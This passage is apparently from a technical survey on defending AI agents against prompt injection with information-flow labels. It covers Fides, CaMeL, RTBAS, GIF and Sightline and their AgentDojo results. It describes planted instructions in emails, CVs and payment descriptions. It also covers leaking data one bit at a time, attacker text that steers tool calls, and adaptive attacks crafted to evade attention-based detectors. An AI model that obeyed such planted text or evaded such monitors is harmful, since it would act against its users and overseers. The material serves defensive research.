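Suppose the user asks the agent to read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The agent can't choose all its tool calls in advance, because whether to create an event depends on the emails' contents. The planner therefore needs some information about those contents.

Fides has a tool for this, `inspect`, which copies a variable into the context along with its label. If the planner inspects the emails themselves, the context becomes untrusted, and a strict policy blocks the calendar event. The planner can instead ask for a yes-or-no answer and inspect only that:

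1. The planner fetches the emails, which go into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and allows only "true" or "false" as the answer.
3. It inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is "true", it asks the quarantined model for the details of the event, which go into a second variable.
5. It creates the event by passing that second variable to the calendar tool.

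The planner receives only one word, not the date, time or participants. An attacker's email can still put an unwanted meeting in the calendar, with details the attacker chose, but it can't make the planner delete a file or forward the inbox.

The answer "true" still comes from untrusted emails, so the context is technically untrusted after step 3. The event goes through only if the policy makes an exception for such short answers.

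Costa and colleagues use the difference between these tasks to define what an agent can do without reading. Let d be the data the agent might find, such as the contents of the inbox, and let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that solve task t when the data are d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence solves it whatever the data are:

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over all possible d.

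Queries to the model don't count as actions. The definition fits the examples only if two calls that pass the same variable count as the same call, even when the variable's contents differ. Forwarding the emails and summarizing them are then both data-independent. The meeting task is data-dependent because no single sequence of actions works for every inbox.

Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand to see how often each kind occurs. They separated the data-independent tasks that need the quarantined model, such as the summary, from those that don't.

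| Setting | Data-independent, variables suffice | Data-independent, quarantined model needed | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

About a quarter of the tasks need only variables, and another half also need the quarantined model. The remaining fifth are data-dependent, meaning the planner needs some information about the data before it can choose its next step.

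### How much a short answer can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from a list of n options carries at most log₂ n bits. If the quarantined model can answer only "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" or "forward the email", its answer carries at most about 1.6 bits. A date within a given year carries at most about 8.5 bits, while ordinary text has no fixed limit on the information it can carry.

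Fides can record how much information an answer can carry by adding the answer's type to its label, with yes-or-no answers ranked below choices from a list, and those below free text. A policy can then allow a payment or booking that depends on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but block one that depends on untrusted free text. It can also be less strict with a yes-or-no answer about a confidential file, since that answer reveals little of the file.

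Another AgentDojo task shows when this is reasonable. The user asks the agent to check the reviews of a Paris hotel and book it for four nights in January if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and reports whether the rating is high enough. A fake review may change the answer and so cause or prevent a booking. But the hotel and the dates come from the user's request, so a reviewer can't change them.

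The limit applies to each answer separately, so a planner can copy out an entire account number by asking enough yes-or-no questions. Ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The label doesn't show how many answers were combined, because the join of two yes-or-no types is still a yes-or-no type.

Repeated small choices can let an attacker control an agent. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL, another dual-model system, in which the planner writes a program for the whole task in advance. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policy checks, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so on each pass the file's text determined which tool the program called next. Although the planner never read the file, an attacker who had altered it could do nearly anything the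 agent could.

Even a one-bit answer can also give an attacker too much control. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". That answer decides whether a confidential document leaves the company. Limiting capacity gives an attacker fewer outcomes to choose from, but each outcome can still do as much harm. Zhou and Zhang conclude that the software must also check whether the source has the authority to make the decision. In the hotel task, the user chose to base the decision on the reviews and presumably accepts either result. A stranger's email has no such authority over the draft, and neither does a quarantined model that has just read one.

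Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit. A reviewer examining a run afterward can see that an untrusted answer passed a check, but can't tell whether it was a harmless exception or a real leak. In LLMbda, their programming language for agents, a program must mark each exception with an explicit command, so a reviewer can find them all. They also sketch a version of this command that accepts a value only if it is on a fixed list and leaves any other value untrusted. They haven't yet proved a limit on how much information can pass through it. Account numbers and payment amounts don't fit on a short list, so short answers don't solve the forged invoice problem.

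Garby and colleagues also point out that the Fides evaluation never used the exception. A booking there required a trusted context, so even the single word "true" would have blocked the hotel reservation. The results below therefore show what variables and a quarantined model achieve without the exception for short answers.

### Attacks on Fides

Costa and colleagues ran Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both planner and quarantined model. Wrappers around the tools labeled each field of a result as it arrived, marking a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark uses it. Fides created variables only for untrusted data and relied on the policies to protect secrets. The policies were the same as for the basic agent, so they checked the integrity of a decision but not of its arguments. The attacker knew the names of the agent's tools and planted instructions to use them.

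The table counts successful attacks, excluding those that Costa and colleagues found AgentDojo had misclassified. AgentDojo has more than 600 pairings of a user task with an attacker goal, so even the basic agent withstood most attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 |
| Fides | 21 | 0 |
| Tool filter | 20 | not tested |

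The "variables only" agent can't open a variable or query a quarantined model, so it never reads untrusted text and is safe without any checks. Fides can open variables, and without checks nothing restricts what it does afterward, so it was about as vulnerable as the tool filter, a defense in which the model discards the tools it won't need before it starts work. Fides' guarantee therefore depends on the label checks, while hiding text in variables lets the agent keep working under them.

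Still, hiding untrusted text from the planner is enough to defeat many attacks. Garby and colleagues estimate that in 97 of the 144 banking pairings, the attack needs a tool call that a program written for the user's task would never contain. For example, a program that only reports recent spending would not include a call to send money, and an attacker can't get one added because the planner never reads the attacker's text.

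With policy checks on, AgentDojo still recorded three successful attacks against Fides. Costa and colleagues discounted them, giving three reasons that apply to such results across the agents they tested. First, AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful if the agent requests a forbidden call, even when the policy blocks it. Second, the policy allowed some of the actions, such as creating a calendar event without participants. Third, one attack makes the agent tell the user that a certain hotel is gorgeous and worth a visit. No policy forbids this, because the agent takes no action and leaks nothing, but the user may well book the hotel. Fides does label the sentence untrusted, so an interface could display a warning or omit the sentence.

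### Completed tasks

The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks. The first figure in each cell is without policy checks and the second is with them. OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

| Setting | Data-independent tasks | Fides, GPT-4o | Fides, o1 | Basic agent, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 95.0% | 63.5% → 59.0% | 77.5% → 64.5% | 70.0% → 48.0% |
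| Travel | 90.0% | 50.0% → 41.0% | 75.0% → 68.0% | 82.0% → 75.0% |
| Banking | 56.2% | 65.0% → 52.5% | 78.8% → 56.2% | 96.2% → 37.5% |
| Slack | 57.1% | 63.8% → 47.6% | 79.0% → 54.3% | 87.6% → 17.1% |

Under the checks, Fides completed about 52 percent of tasks with GPT-4o and 62 percent with o1, compared with 41 and 45 percent for the basic agent. These averages are weighted by the number of tasks in each setting. Hiding text from the context therefore recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks, and it recovered more with the stronger model. But basic agents without checks still completed far more, about 80 percent with either model.

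GPT-4o often mixed up the variables' names or failed to query the quarantined model when it should have. As a result, Fides scored 61 percent even with no policy in force, against 82 percent for the basic agent. With o1, the difference was only about 3 points.

The checks lowered Fides's task completion most in banking and Slack, where over 40 percent of the tasks are data-dependent. Hiding doesn't help with banking tasks that consist of following a file's instructions, because the planner has to read the file to know what to do. With o1, Fides completed 56.2 percent of the banking tasks, which equals the data-independent share, and in Slack it came within 3 points of the data-independent share. A better planner would gain little in either under the same policies. In workspace and travel, o1 was more than 20 points short of the data-independent share, so a better planner could complete more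 tasks there.

The match in banking is less exact than it looks, because agents sometimes complete data-dependent tasks by luck. In one such task, the user asks the agent to change the password if there is a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the transaction descriptions but left the amounts visible. GPT-4o judged one large amount suspicious and changed the password without opening any descriptions, so the context stayed trusted and the policy allowed the change. Outside the benchmark, a stranger could trigger a password change by sending a large enough transfer, since the sender chooses the amount.

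Guessing inflated other results as well. No travel task can be solved with variables alone, yet the agent limited to them completed 43 percent of these tasks with GPT-4o. It recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings. In a banking task about the price of a New Year's gift, it picked the only transaction dated January 1. With o1, the same agent completed 2 percent of the travel tasks. AgentDojo checks only the outcome, so a lucky guess counts as a success. Some of Fides' successes may also be guesses.

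Hiding text can also remove information the planner needs. When a user asked for a password reset link, Fides with GPT-4o returned the wrong one because it couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest that a planner with access to the labels could choose only links from trusted addresses.

With checks on and GPT-4o as the model, Fides completed about 53 percent of tasks under attack, roughly the same as without attacks. The basic agent, which has no checks, completed 82 percent of tasks without attacks and about 70 percent under attack.

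### Newer models

GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024. Kolluri and colleagues came closest to a rerun, using the same policies with more recent models. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without making any call that would have needed human approval.

| Model | Basic agent with labels | Fides | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
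| o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

These figures aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones. Costa and colleagues' agent received a notice when a policy blocked a call, and could then try another approach. In the rerun, forbidden calls went ahead as if a person had approved them, and tasks with such calls didn't count as completed without help. This may have made Fides look slightly worse.

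Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 improved Fides by only 7 points. Changing the planner's instructions helped more. Fides doesn't tell the model which policies apply, so the model sometimes opens a variable unnecessarily and loses the permission it needs for the next step. Prudentia's tool descriptions state the policy for each tool, and before the model opens a variable, it is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterward. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7 percent of tasks without help, about as many as the basic agent completed when a person approved every call (72.3 percent). GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with Fides, so the extra planning seems to need a capable model.

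Hiding untrusted text can even help an agent complete more tasks. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent has to comment on or upvote posts on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites while attackers plant instructions in the posts. Prudentia replaced all user-written text with variables, and no attack succeeded. With GPT-4o, it completed 75.0 percent of the GitLab tasks and 55.6 percent of the Reddit tasks, compared with 64.6 and 36.1 percent for a basic agent, which the planted instructions often confused. These tasks suit the method well, though, because an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

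CaMeL still has difficulty with banking tasks when it uses newer models. Garby and colleagues ran it on the 16 banking tasks with two recent models. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7 percent of runs without its policy checks and 37.5 percent with them. With MiMo-v2.5, the checks reduced completion from 70.8 to 37.5 percent. Each figure comes from only 48 runs and has a wide margin of error, but the identical results with checks suggest that the limit comes from the policies rather than the models.

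*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested Fides' label policy on AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, with one of the benchmark's own defenses also on. The agent completed 33.2 percent of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 0.6 percent of cases. With a different policy, also based on where data came from, the same agent completed 62.5 percent of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 0.9 percent of cases.

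Hiding text also makes an agent slower and more expensive. With GPT-4o, Kolluri and colleagues put the average cost of an AgentDojo task at 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for Fides, and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia, depending on the setting. In banking, Prudentia cost about ten times as much as the basic agent. Most of the extra cost comes from longer instructions and more rounds with the model. Neither team tried to reduce it, but Costa and colleagues suggest that the planner could put several questions to the quarantined model at once.

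## Estimating which tokens influenced an output

Hiding text from the planner doesn't help when the planner has to read it to do the task. The other remedy for label creep is to keep only the labels of the inputs that influenced the output. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues introduced this idea for language models in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024) and called it permissive propagation.

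In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted page that puts the population at about 8.4 million and an untrusted page that puts it at around 8 million. The agent answers "8.4 million". The cautious rule marks this answer as untrusted because the model read both pages, even though the trusted page alone would have led to the same answer.

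If a system estimates that an untrusted page did not influence an answer, it can act on that estimate in two ways. It can delete the page, run the model again and return the new answer. The model did not receive the page in that second run, so the label "trusted" is correct even if the estimate was wrong. Alternatively, the system can keep the original answer and drop the page's label, but the answer is then mislabeled if the page did influence it.

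Deletion leaves a small gap because the system decides what to delete after examining the full context, so restricted text can affect that decision. If there are only two labels, the decision carries at most one bit of information, like the yes-or-no answers in the previous section. An attacker could influence the decision to keep the untrusted page in the context, but the output would then carry the untrusted label.

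### Searching for a smaller context

Siddiqui and colleagues delete and regenerate. Their program works as follows:

1. The model answers from the full context.
2. The program picks a label less restrictive than the context label. It keeps every document that may flow to that label and sets the others aside.
3. It measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answer from the remaining documents.
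4. If the answer is almost as likely as before, the program accepts the label and tries even less restrictive ones. Otherwise, it searches no further in that direction.
5. The model answers again, using only the documents that the chosen label allows. The program returns this new answer with the new label.

Step 3 uses perplexity, a standard measure of how much a text surprises a model. If the model gives the n tokens of the answer the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

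(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The program accepts a smaller context if it raises the perplexity by no more than a fixed tolerance, λ. Suppose λ = 0.2 and every token has probability 0.8 with the full context, which gives a perplexity of 1.25. If the probabilities fall to 0.7 with the smaller context, the perplexity rises to about 1.43, and the program accepts the smaller context. If they fall to 0.5, the perplexity rises to 2, and the program rejects it.

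Suppose the agent in Alex's mailbox has read Priya's sales preview and Marco's question, and has drafted "Thanks, I'll get back to you next week". The context label is {Alex}. To test the label {Alex, Marco}, the program keeps Alex's request and Marco's email but leaves out Priya's preview. The draft is about as likely without the preview, so the model writes the reply again without it, and the agent may send the new reply to Marco. A reply that quoted the sales figures would be much less likely without the preview, so it would keep the label {Alex}.

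If the developer knows from the start that the reply is for Marco, the program doesn't need to search. As Siddiqui and colleagues point out, it can retrieve only documents that Marco may read. The search is useful when the agent reads first and decides later what to do with the result.

Testing every subset of n documents would take 2ⁿ model calls. The program tests labels instead, so the number of calls depends on how many labels there are and how they are ordered. With a few strictly ordered levels, it needs at most one test per level. When labels are lists of readers, most are not comparable, and the number of tests can still grow exponentially. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates 16 to 64 extra calls for typical schemes with four to six levels. That estimate is too high for strictly ordered levels, because the search stops at the first level that fails.

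Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search with two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. In the hardest test, each question came with 14 documents that all had different labels, so there were 16,384 possible combinations. The search found exactly the right combinations for 86 percent of 64 questions with either size. When they instead asked the model which documents it had used, the smaller version was right 1.6 percent of the time and the larger one 12.7 percent.

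The second test used pairs of news articles, one trusted and one not. A looser label was possible for 647 of the 3,465 questions, and the smaller model found it for 57 percent of those 647. But 23 percent of the labels it loosened were too loose, because the original answer depended on the untrusted article. Those labels would have been false if the system had kept the original answers, but it regenerates them without the untrusted article, which makes the labels correct and the answers worse.

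The third test, which was closest to an agent's work, used 40 short conversations in which a model searched the web, a mailbox or a calendar. A looser label was possible in 20 of them, and the search found it in 17 of those with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. In these cases, the regenerated answers matched the reference answers about as well as the originals did.

An attacker can still reduce the benefit by planting distracting text that prevents the search from finding a looser label. The method also assigns a label without checking whether a policy allows the output to be released, as *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes.

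### Masking before each tool call

RTBAS adds that check and applies the idea to every step of an agent. Before the agent acts, a screener picks out the regions of the history, such as messages or fields of a tool result, that are relevant to the next step. The program joins the labels of these regions and masks every region whose label is not allowed to flow to the result. The model then chooses a tool call from the masked history. If the policy forbids that call under the joined label, the program asks the user whether to run it. If the call runs, its result gets both the joined label and the tool's own label.

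Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a user's recent Venmo payments. One is a small payment from Mallory, with a description instructing the agent to send her $100. If the screener marks the description as relevant, the joined label is untrusted, and a payment needs the user's approval. If the screener marks it as irrelevant, and nothing else untrusted is relevant, the program masks the description, so Mallory's instruction never reaches the model. Provided the original labels are correct, the screener's mistakes can lead to unnecessary questions or missing information, but they don't let the payment through unnoticed.

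The screener has two versions. In the first, a separate language model reads the history, with the regions numbered, and lists the relevant ones. The second uses attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it computes the next. The agent first writes a preliminary message from the full history. A small open model then processes the history and this message. A neural network uses the small model's attention weights, scaled by how strongly they affect the output, to classify each region as relevant or not. The agent then discards the preliminary message and writes a new one from the masked history.

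The attention version classified 81 percent of the regions correctly in an offline test. That would be a poor rate for a system that simply dropped labels, but here an error only costs the user some convenience. (The classifier learned from 40 AgentDojo test cases, so its results on AgentDojo may be somewhat flattering.)

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One other attack used text that the labels wrongly marked as trusted, so the system didn't track it. Under attack, RTBAS reduced task completion by less than 1 percent with the judge model and 3 percent with the attention version, compared with an agent with no defense. Without attacks, the losses were 10 and 7.4 percent. The losses were largest on the Slack tasks, where the two versions completed only 22 and 33 percent, because many of these tasks consist of reading an untrusted website and acting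 on its contents. No screener can help with those tasks, since the untrusted text is relevant. The test skipped forbidden calls, and the agent would have completed more tasks if a user had been there to approve them.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks about accidental leaks, in which an agent shops, books flights or manages payments with private data in its history. An agent that asked about every call asked unnecessarily in 30 percent of cases. This fell to 8 percent with the judge model and 16 percent with attention weights. Each version also failed to ask in 4 tasks that needed private data. The agent then continued with the data masked, so the task could fail but the data didn't leak.

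Regeneration roughly doubles the cost and time per task. Without a defense, an average banking task cost 1.5 cents and took 4.4 seconds. With the attention version, it cost 2.8 cents and took 8.7 seconds, and with the judge model, it cost 3.2 cents and took 9.7 seconds.

### Measuring the flow in bits

The other two methods examine the output after the model has written it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that such a method could replace all-or-nothing labels with a measure of how much information each output carries about each labeled input. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) define such a measure, called geometric information flow.

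The paper's main example is an agent that screens job applicants. The system prompt tells it to recommend only people with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but has added an instruction to the CV to recommend this candidate regardless of the criteria, at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. Of the information flowing into the recommendation, GIF attributes 82 bits to the planted instruction, 27 bits to the system prompt and 16 bits to the rest of the context.

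A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF takes one span of text, such as the planted instruction, and adds a small random change U to its embeddings, leaving the rest of the prompt the same. Each number in U comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ. This can shift the model's probabilities for the next token, Y. The flow is the mutual information between U and Y, which is how many bits an observer learns about U, on average, by seeing Y. If changing the span doesn't affect the probabilities, the flow is zero.

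Computing this exactly would require averaging a large model's output over all possible changes. Štorek and colleagues therefore replace the model with a simpler system, a Gaussian channel:

Z = AU + N

The matrix A determines how strongly the output responds to each change, and N is random noise with variance 1 in every direction. The mutual information between U and Z is the uncertainty about Z before an observer knows U, minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. For a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the uncertainty is ½ log det Σ plus a constant. Before the observer knows U, the covariance of Z is I + τAAᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Once U is known, only the noise is left, with covariance I. The constants cancel and log det I is zero, which leaves

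flow = ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ)

With a single direction, A is a number a, and the flow is ½ log₂(1 + τa²) bits. This is 0 bits if a = 0, 1 bit if τa² = 3, and 2 bits if τa² = 15. The contributions of independent directions add up. A span of several tokens has thousands of embedding coordinates, so the total can reach dozens of bits.

The remaining step is to choose A so that the channel behaves like the model. Štorek and colleagues set

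A = F^½WJ

The matrix J describes how the model's internal state moves when the embeddings change slightly. W converts that state into a score for each possible next token. F converts changes in the scores into changes in the probabilities, and equals diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of next-token probabilities. With this choice, a small change u shifts the output of the channel and the output of the model by the same amount, ½‖Au‖², up to an error that becomes negligible for small u. (The shift is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which indicates how easily one can tell two distributions apart.)

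The true flow equals the average divergence between the model's output after each change and the mean of all these outputs. If one replaces that mean with the model's original output, the result can only get larger, so it is an upper bound. For small changes, this bound equals the channel formula to first order in τ. Hence

true flow ≤ ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ) + o(τ)

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero.

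### What the GIF proof covers

Štorek and colleagues checked this derivation in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The theorem covers a fixed prompt, a chosen span and the next token at one position. It assumes that the model's internal state responds almost linearly to small changes in the original embeddings, with an error of at most a constant times the square of the change. Under that assumption, the formula doesn't underestimate the flow from random changes as they shrink toward zero.

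The theorem doesn't cover rewriting the text. Replacing "$200K" with "$90K", or deleting the sentence, changes the embeddings by a large step, and the model may behave differently there than it does close to the original text. The theorem also doesn't bound the error for any particular τ. So the 82 bits describe sensitivity to small random changes at a chosen scale. They don't mean that someone who reads the recommendation could recover 82 bits of the CV.

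The practical version adds further approximations. An exact calculation needs one backward pass for each dimension of the model's internal state, and the models tested have up to 5,376. Štorek and colleagues instead use a few random probes to estimate the trace of AᵀA, which gives the flow for small τ. The Lean proof assumes that this estimator, Hutch++, is accurate. In a test on 150 output tokens, even the setting that used the least compute ranked the input tokens in nearly the same order as the exact calculation (correlation 0.957), but the sizes of the scores were much less accurate.

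Štorek and colleagues mostly use the ranking. They count how many of the top 5 to 50 tokens belong to a known injection or known private data, and check whether this count separates runs that broke the rules from runs that didn't. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores above a randomly chosen good one, so 50 percent is no better than chance. Averaged over six models, the AUROC ranged from 75 to 91 percent on AgentDojo, but only from 64 to 75 percent on AgentDAM, a benchmark of privacy leaks by browser agents. GIF usually did better than the attention screener from RTBAS. This test requires knowing in advance which tokens are malicious, which a real defense doesn't know.

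A large flow can also be harmless. An honest CV should influence a hiring recommendation, even though the applicant is an untrusted source. Štorek and colleagues therefore show the most influential spans to a language model, which allows or denies the action. Given one to three spans, the model did 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as it did when given the whole transcript. On the two prompt injection benchmarks, showing it one span took about a third as many tokens as showing it the whole transcript. This saves money, but the decision again depends on a model that has read the attacker's text.

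### Calibrating the error rate

*Sightline* identifies a weakness in measures of this kind. The formula for A contains F, which approaches zero as the model becomes certain of its next token, so GIF can measure almost no flow from an input that decided the output. For example, a model might choose between "approve" and "reject" based on a number u, with the score of "approve" exceeding that of "reject" by 20u. At u = 1, the model is almost certain to approve, and a small change to u has almost no effect, so the measured influence is below one in a million. But at u = −1, the model rejects. This is consistent with the GIF theorem, which concerns only small changes, but it matters for agents because many of their decisions are short and confident. In about one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, left less than 1 percent of the probability to other tokens.

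Another common test removes one input and checks whether the output becomes less likely. This fails when a text appears twice, because removing just one copy doesn't make the output less likely, so both copies seem irrelevant. Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it regenerates the answer, so if a trusted copy remains, the new answer comes from trusted text.

Sightline uses attention weights, because attention is the only operation in a standard language model that moves information from one token's position to another. Sightline proves that an input can't affect the output, to first order, unless later positions attend to it. However, a model may attend to text without using it. Sightline also proves that very weak attention doesn't rule out influence. Attention weights alone can't give a guarantee, so Sightline relies on statistics instead.

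For each input, Sightline records how strongly the output attends to it in each of the model's attention heads (1,152 in Qwen3-8B). A simple classifier, trained on calls with known answers, combines these measurements into a score. The program drops an input's label if its score falls below a threshold.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction. Suppose there are 999 groups of calibration calls, and the developer will accept a miss rate of 1 percent. The program draws from each group one input that influenced the output of its call, and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a new influential input comes from the same source as these, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The program misses the input only if its score is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of at most 1 percent.

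The main test used prompts from 2,103 families of open-source programs. A language model invented realistic values for the blanks in the prompts, and three other models judged which values had influenced each output. Only 12 to 14 percent of the inputs had no influence, so the cautious rule was right about most of them in these programs. An agent that reads a lot of irrelevant material has more to gain from estimating influence.

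The table below gives the range of results across four open models. It includes *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces an output back to the texts with the highest attention weights. Here, AUROC is the probability that an influential input scores higher than one with no influence.

| Method | Unnecessary labels removed at a target miss rate of 1% | AUROC when text is duplicated | AUROC on the most confident outputs |
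|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 43.9–65.6% | 99.0–100.0% | 90.9–96.0% |
| AttnTrace | 21.8–26.8% | 70.6–95.9% | 78.6–86.3% |
| Attention screener from RTBAS | 14.7–29.4% | 84.2–98.7% | 82.8–88.5% |
| Removing one input | 13.2–18.9% | 54.0–68.8% | 84.2–88.9% |
| GIF | 0.6–12.1% | 62.6–73.7% | 62.5–75.3% |

GIF removes few labels because, when the model is confident in its output, some of the inputs that decided that output score close to zero. The threshold has to be extremely low to avoid missing them, and few harmless inputs then fall below it. Sightline was also faster, taking 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, while GIF took 7 to 14 times as long. For closed models whose attention weights aren't available, a small open model can process the same text instead, with little loss of accuracy.

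The Sightline paper then tests its method on an agent. It runs Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo under attack and replays 120 tool-call turns from 106 episodes, which contain 517 pairs of an input and a tool call. It sets the target miss rate at 5 percent, calibrates on some episodes and tests on others, and repeats this over 200 random splits. Sightline removes 50.0 percent of the unnecessary labels, with an episode miss rate of 3.9 percent. AttnTrace removes 38.3 percent, and each of the other six methods, including GIF and the screener from RTBAS, removes at most 15.7 percent.

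In a further test, the consequential-action rule still blocked all 34 attack calls after Sightline had removed labels. The sample is small enough that the true failure rate could be up to about 8 percent, if the calls are treated as independent. The comparison with RTBAS is also limited because it covers only the screener. The complete RTBAS system masks text and regenerates the output, so a missed influence doesn't produce a false label.

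### Estimated labels and attackers

A miss rate of 1 percent is an average over calls that resemble the calibration data. An attacker can try thousands of wordings of an email and keep one that steers the agent while scoring below the threshold. Sightline's theorem assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling them all together wouldn't change the probabilities. A text written to defeat the classifier violates that assumption, so the theorem no longer limits the miss rate. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks exposed the same problem in other defenses.

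Even without an attacker, misses can be more common where they are dangerous. In one analysis, Sightline missed 5 percent of influential inputs overall but 10.1 percent in the most confident fifth of outputs. A developer can calibrate that fifth separately, but an attacker may find another group of outputs with a high miss rate that nobody has calibrated.

The argument for estimated labels is that they may be hard to evade. The attacker's text has to control the output while appearing to have no influence on it, and these aims conflict. *AttnTrace* tests this directly, using optimization to adjust a malicious text so that it produces the attacker's output while the model's attention to it stays low. To make evasion easier, the defender used attention from only one layer of the model, but it was still difficult to get the attention low enough to avoid detection.

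*AttriGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for a defense that judges whether outside text caused a tool call. Its adaptive attacker had up to 200 attempts on each of 61 AgentDojo cases. A second test, with Gemini 2.5, raised the limit to 500. The attacker also tried to manipulate the defense's judging stage. Attacks succeeded much less often against this defense than against the others tested.

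These results show that evasion takes effort, but failing to find a text that evades detection doesn't prove that none exists. Sightline constructs an attention head in which an input receives about two billionths of the attention, although changing that input would reverse the output. It found no such case in its data, where every influential input received noticeable attention from at least 11 heads. But nobody had written those inputs to avoid attention, and AgentDojo's stock attacks are designed to steer the agent, not to hide from an attention classifier. AttnTrace can also fail without an attacker. In Sightline's tests of prompts containing a unique name or number that the output repeated, AttnTrace reported the flow in only 34 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model, while Sightline reported all 476.

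An estimated label is therefore too weak to be the only safeguard against a stranger's email triggering a payment. It is more useful against the agent's own mistakes. Priya isn't trying to hide her sales figures from a classifier, so a measured miss rate gives some indication of how often Alex's agent would leak them to Marco, as long as the calibration data resemble Alex's mail. Estimates can also help investigators after an incident. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that examines records of an agent's past runs and traces how outside text may have led to an action. If NeuroTaint misses an influence, the investigation is less complete, but no action depends on its estimate.

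*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* keeps the cautious labels but estimates influence at the point of release. When restricted data may be about to leave, a separate model call checks the proposed message for copies, paraphrases and coded references to any of the restricted records the agent has read. The labels never miss a record, but the final decision still depends on a model's judgement.

For rules that have to withstand an attacker, a developer can use the estimate to decide what to mask and then generate the output again, as RTBAS does. Sightline could replace the screener in such a system. An attacker who manipulated Sightline's estimate would only get their own text removed from the context. This approach requires a second model call at every step, and tasks that depend on untrusted text still need someone's permission.

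## Deliberate release: declassification, endorsement and human approval

An agent whose labels can only get stricter can't do some ordinary work. When a company announces its sales figures, it has to send them to people who weren't allowed to see them before. An accountant's assistant has to act on invoices from outside suppliers, even though every invoice is untrusted. A usable system therefore needs exceptions to its rules, and it must keep attackers from triggering them.

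### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification is a deliberate, authorized release of data to people its label would exclude. Suppose Priya decides that Marco may see her sales preview after all. The software then adds Marco to the preview's readers:

(trusted, {Alex, Priya}) → (trusted, {Alex, Priya, Marco})

Endorsement is a deliberate, authorized decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Suppose Vera, the outside supplier, emails a list of parts to reorder. Alex reads the list and tells the agent to follow it. The readers stay the same, but the integrity changes:

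(untrusted, {Alex, Vera}) → (trusted, {Alex, Vera})

Declassification and endorsement both move a label down the order ⊑, which joining labels never does. Neither implies the other. After the endorsement, the agent may order the parts, but the confidentiality rule still forbids it from forwarding Vera's email to Marco.

A narrower exception allows a single tool call that would otherwise break a rule, without changing any labels. RTBAS prompts the user to approve or reject such a call.

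### Robust declassification and the Teams policy

An attacker who can't read a secret may try to get the agent to release it. Robust declassification, which Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed in 2001, is meant to prevent this. Data may go beyond its permitted readers only when trusted data alone led to the decision to send it. Combined with the confidentiality rule, under which everyone who can read the channel (R) must be allowed to read the data (S), this gives:

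allow if R ⊆ S, or if the context is trusted

The Teams policy described earlier, which Microsoft published in June 2026, implements this rule. It allows a message if the context is trusted or if all the channel's members may read the text. Otherwise, it asks the user and lists the people who would gain access. (The policy can also refuse. But the condition for asking holds whenever the software can work out who would gain access, so a refusal should occur only if the lookup fails.)

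Suppose the channel's members are Alex, Priya and Marco. In the second and third cases below, the message text comes from a stored variable, so it keeps its own label.

| Message | Context | Who may read the text | Members who may not | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's sales preview, after the agent has read only colleagues' mail | trusted | Alex, Priya | not checked | allow |
| An agenda that Priya sent to the whole team, after the agent has read Vera's email | untrusted | Alex, Priya, Marco | none | allow |
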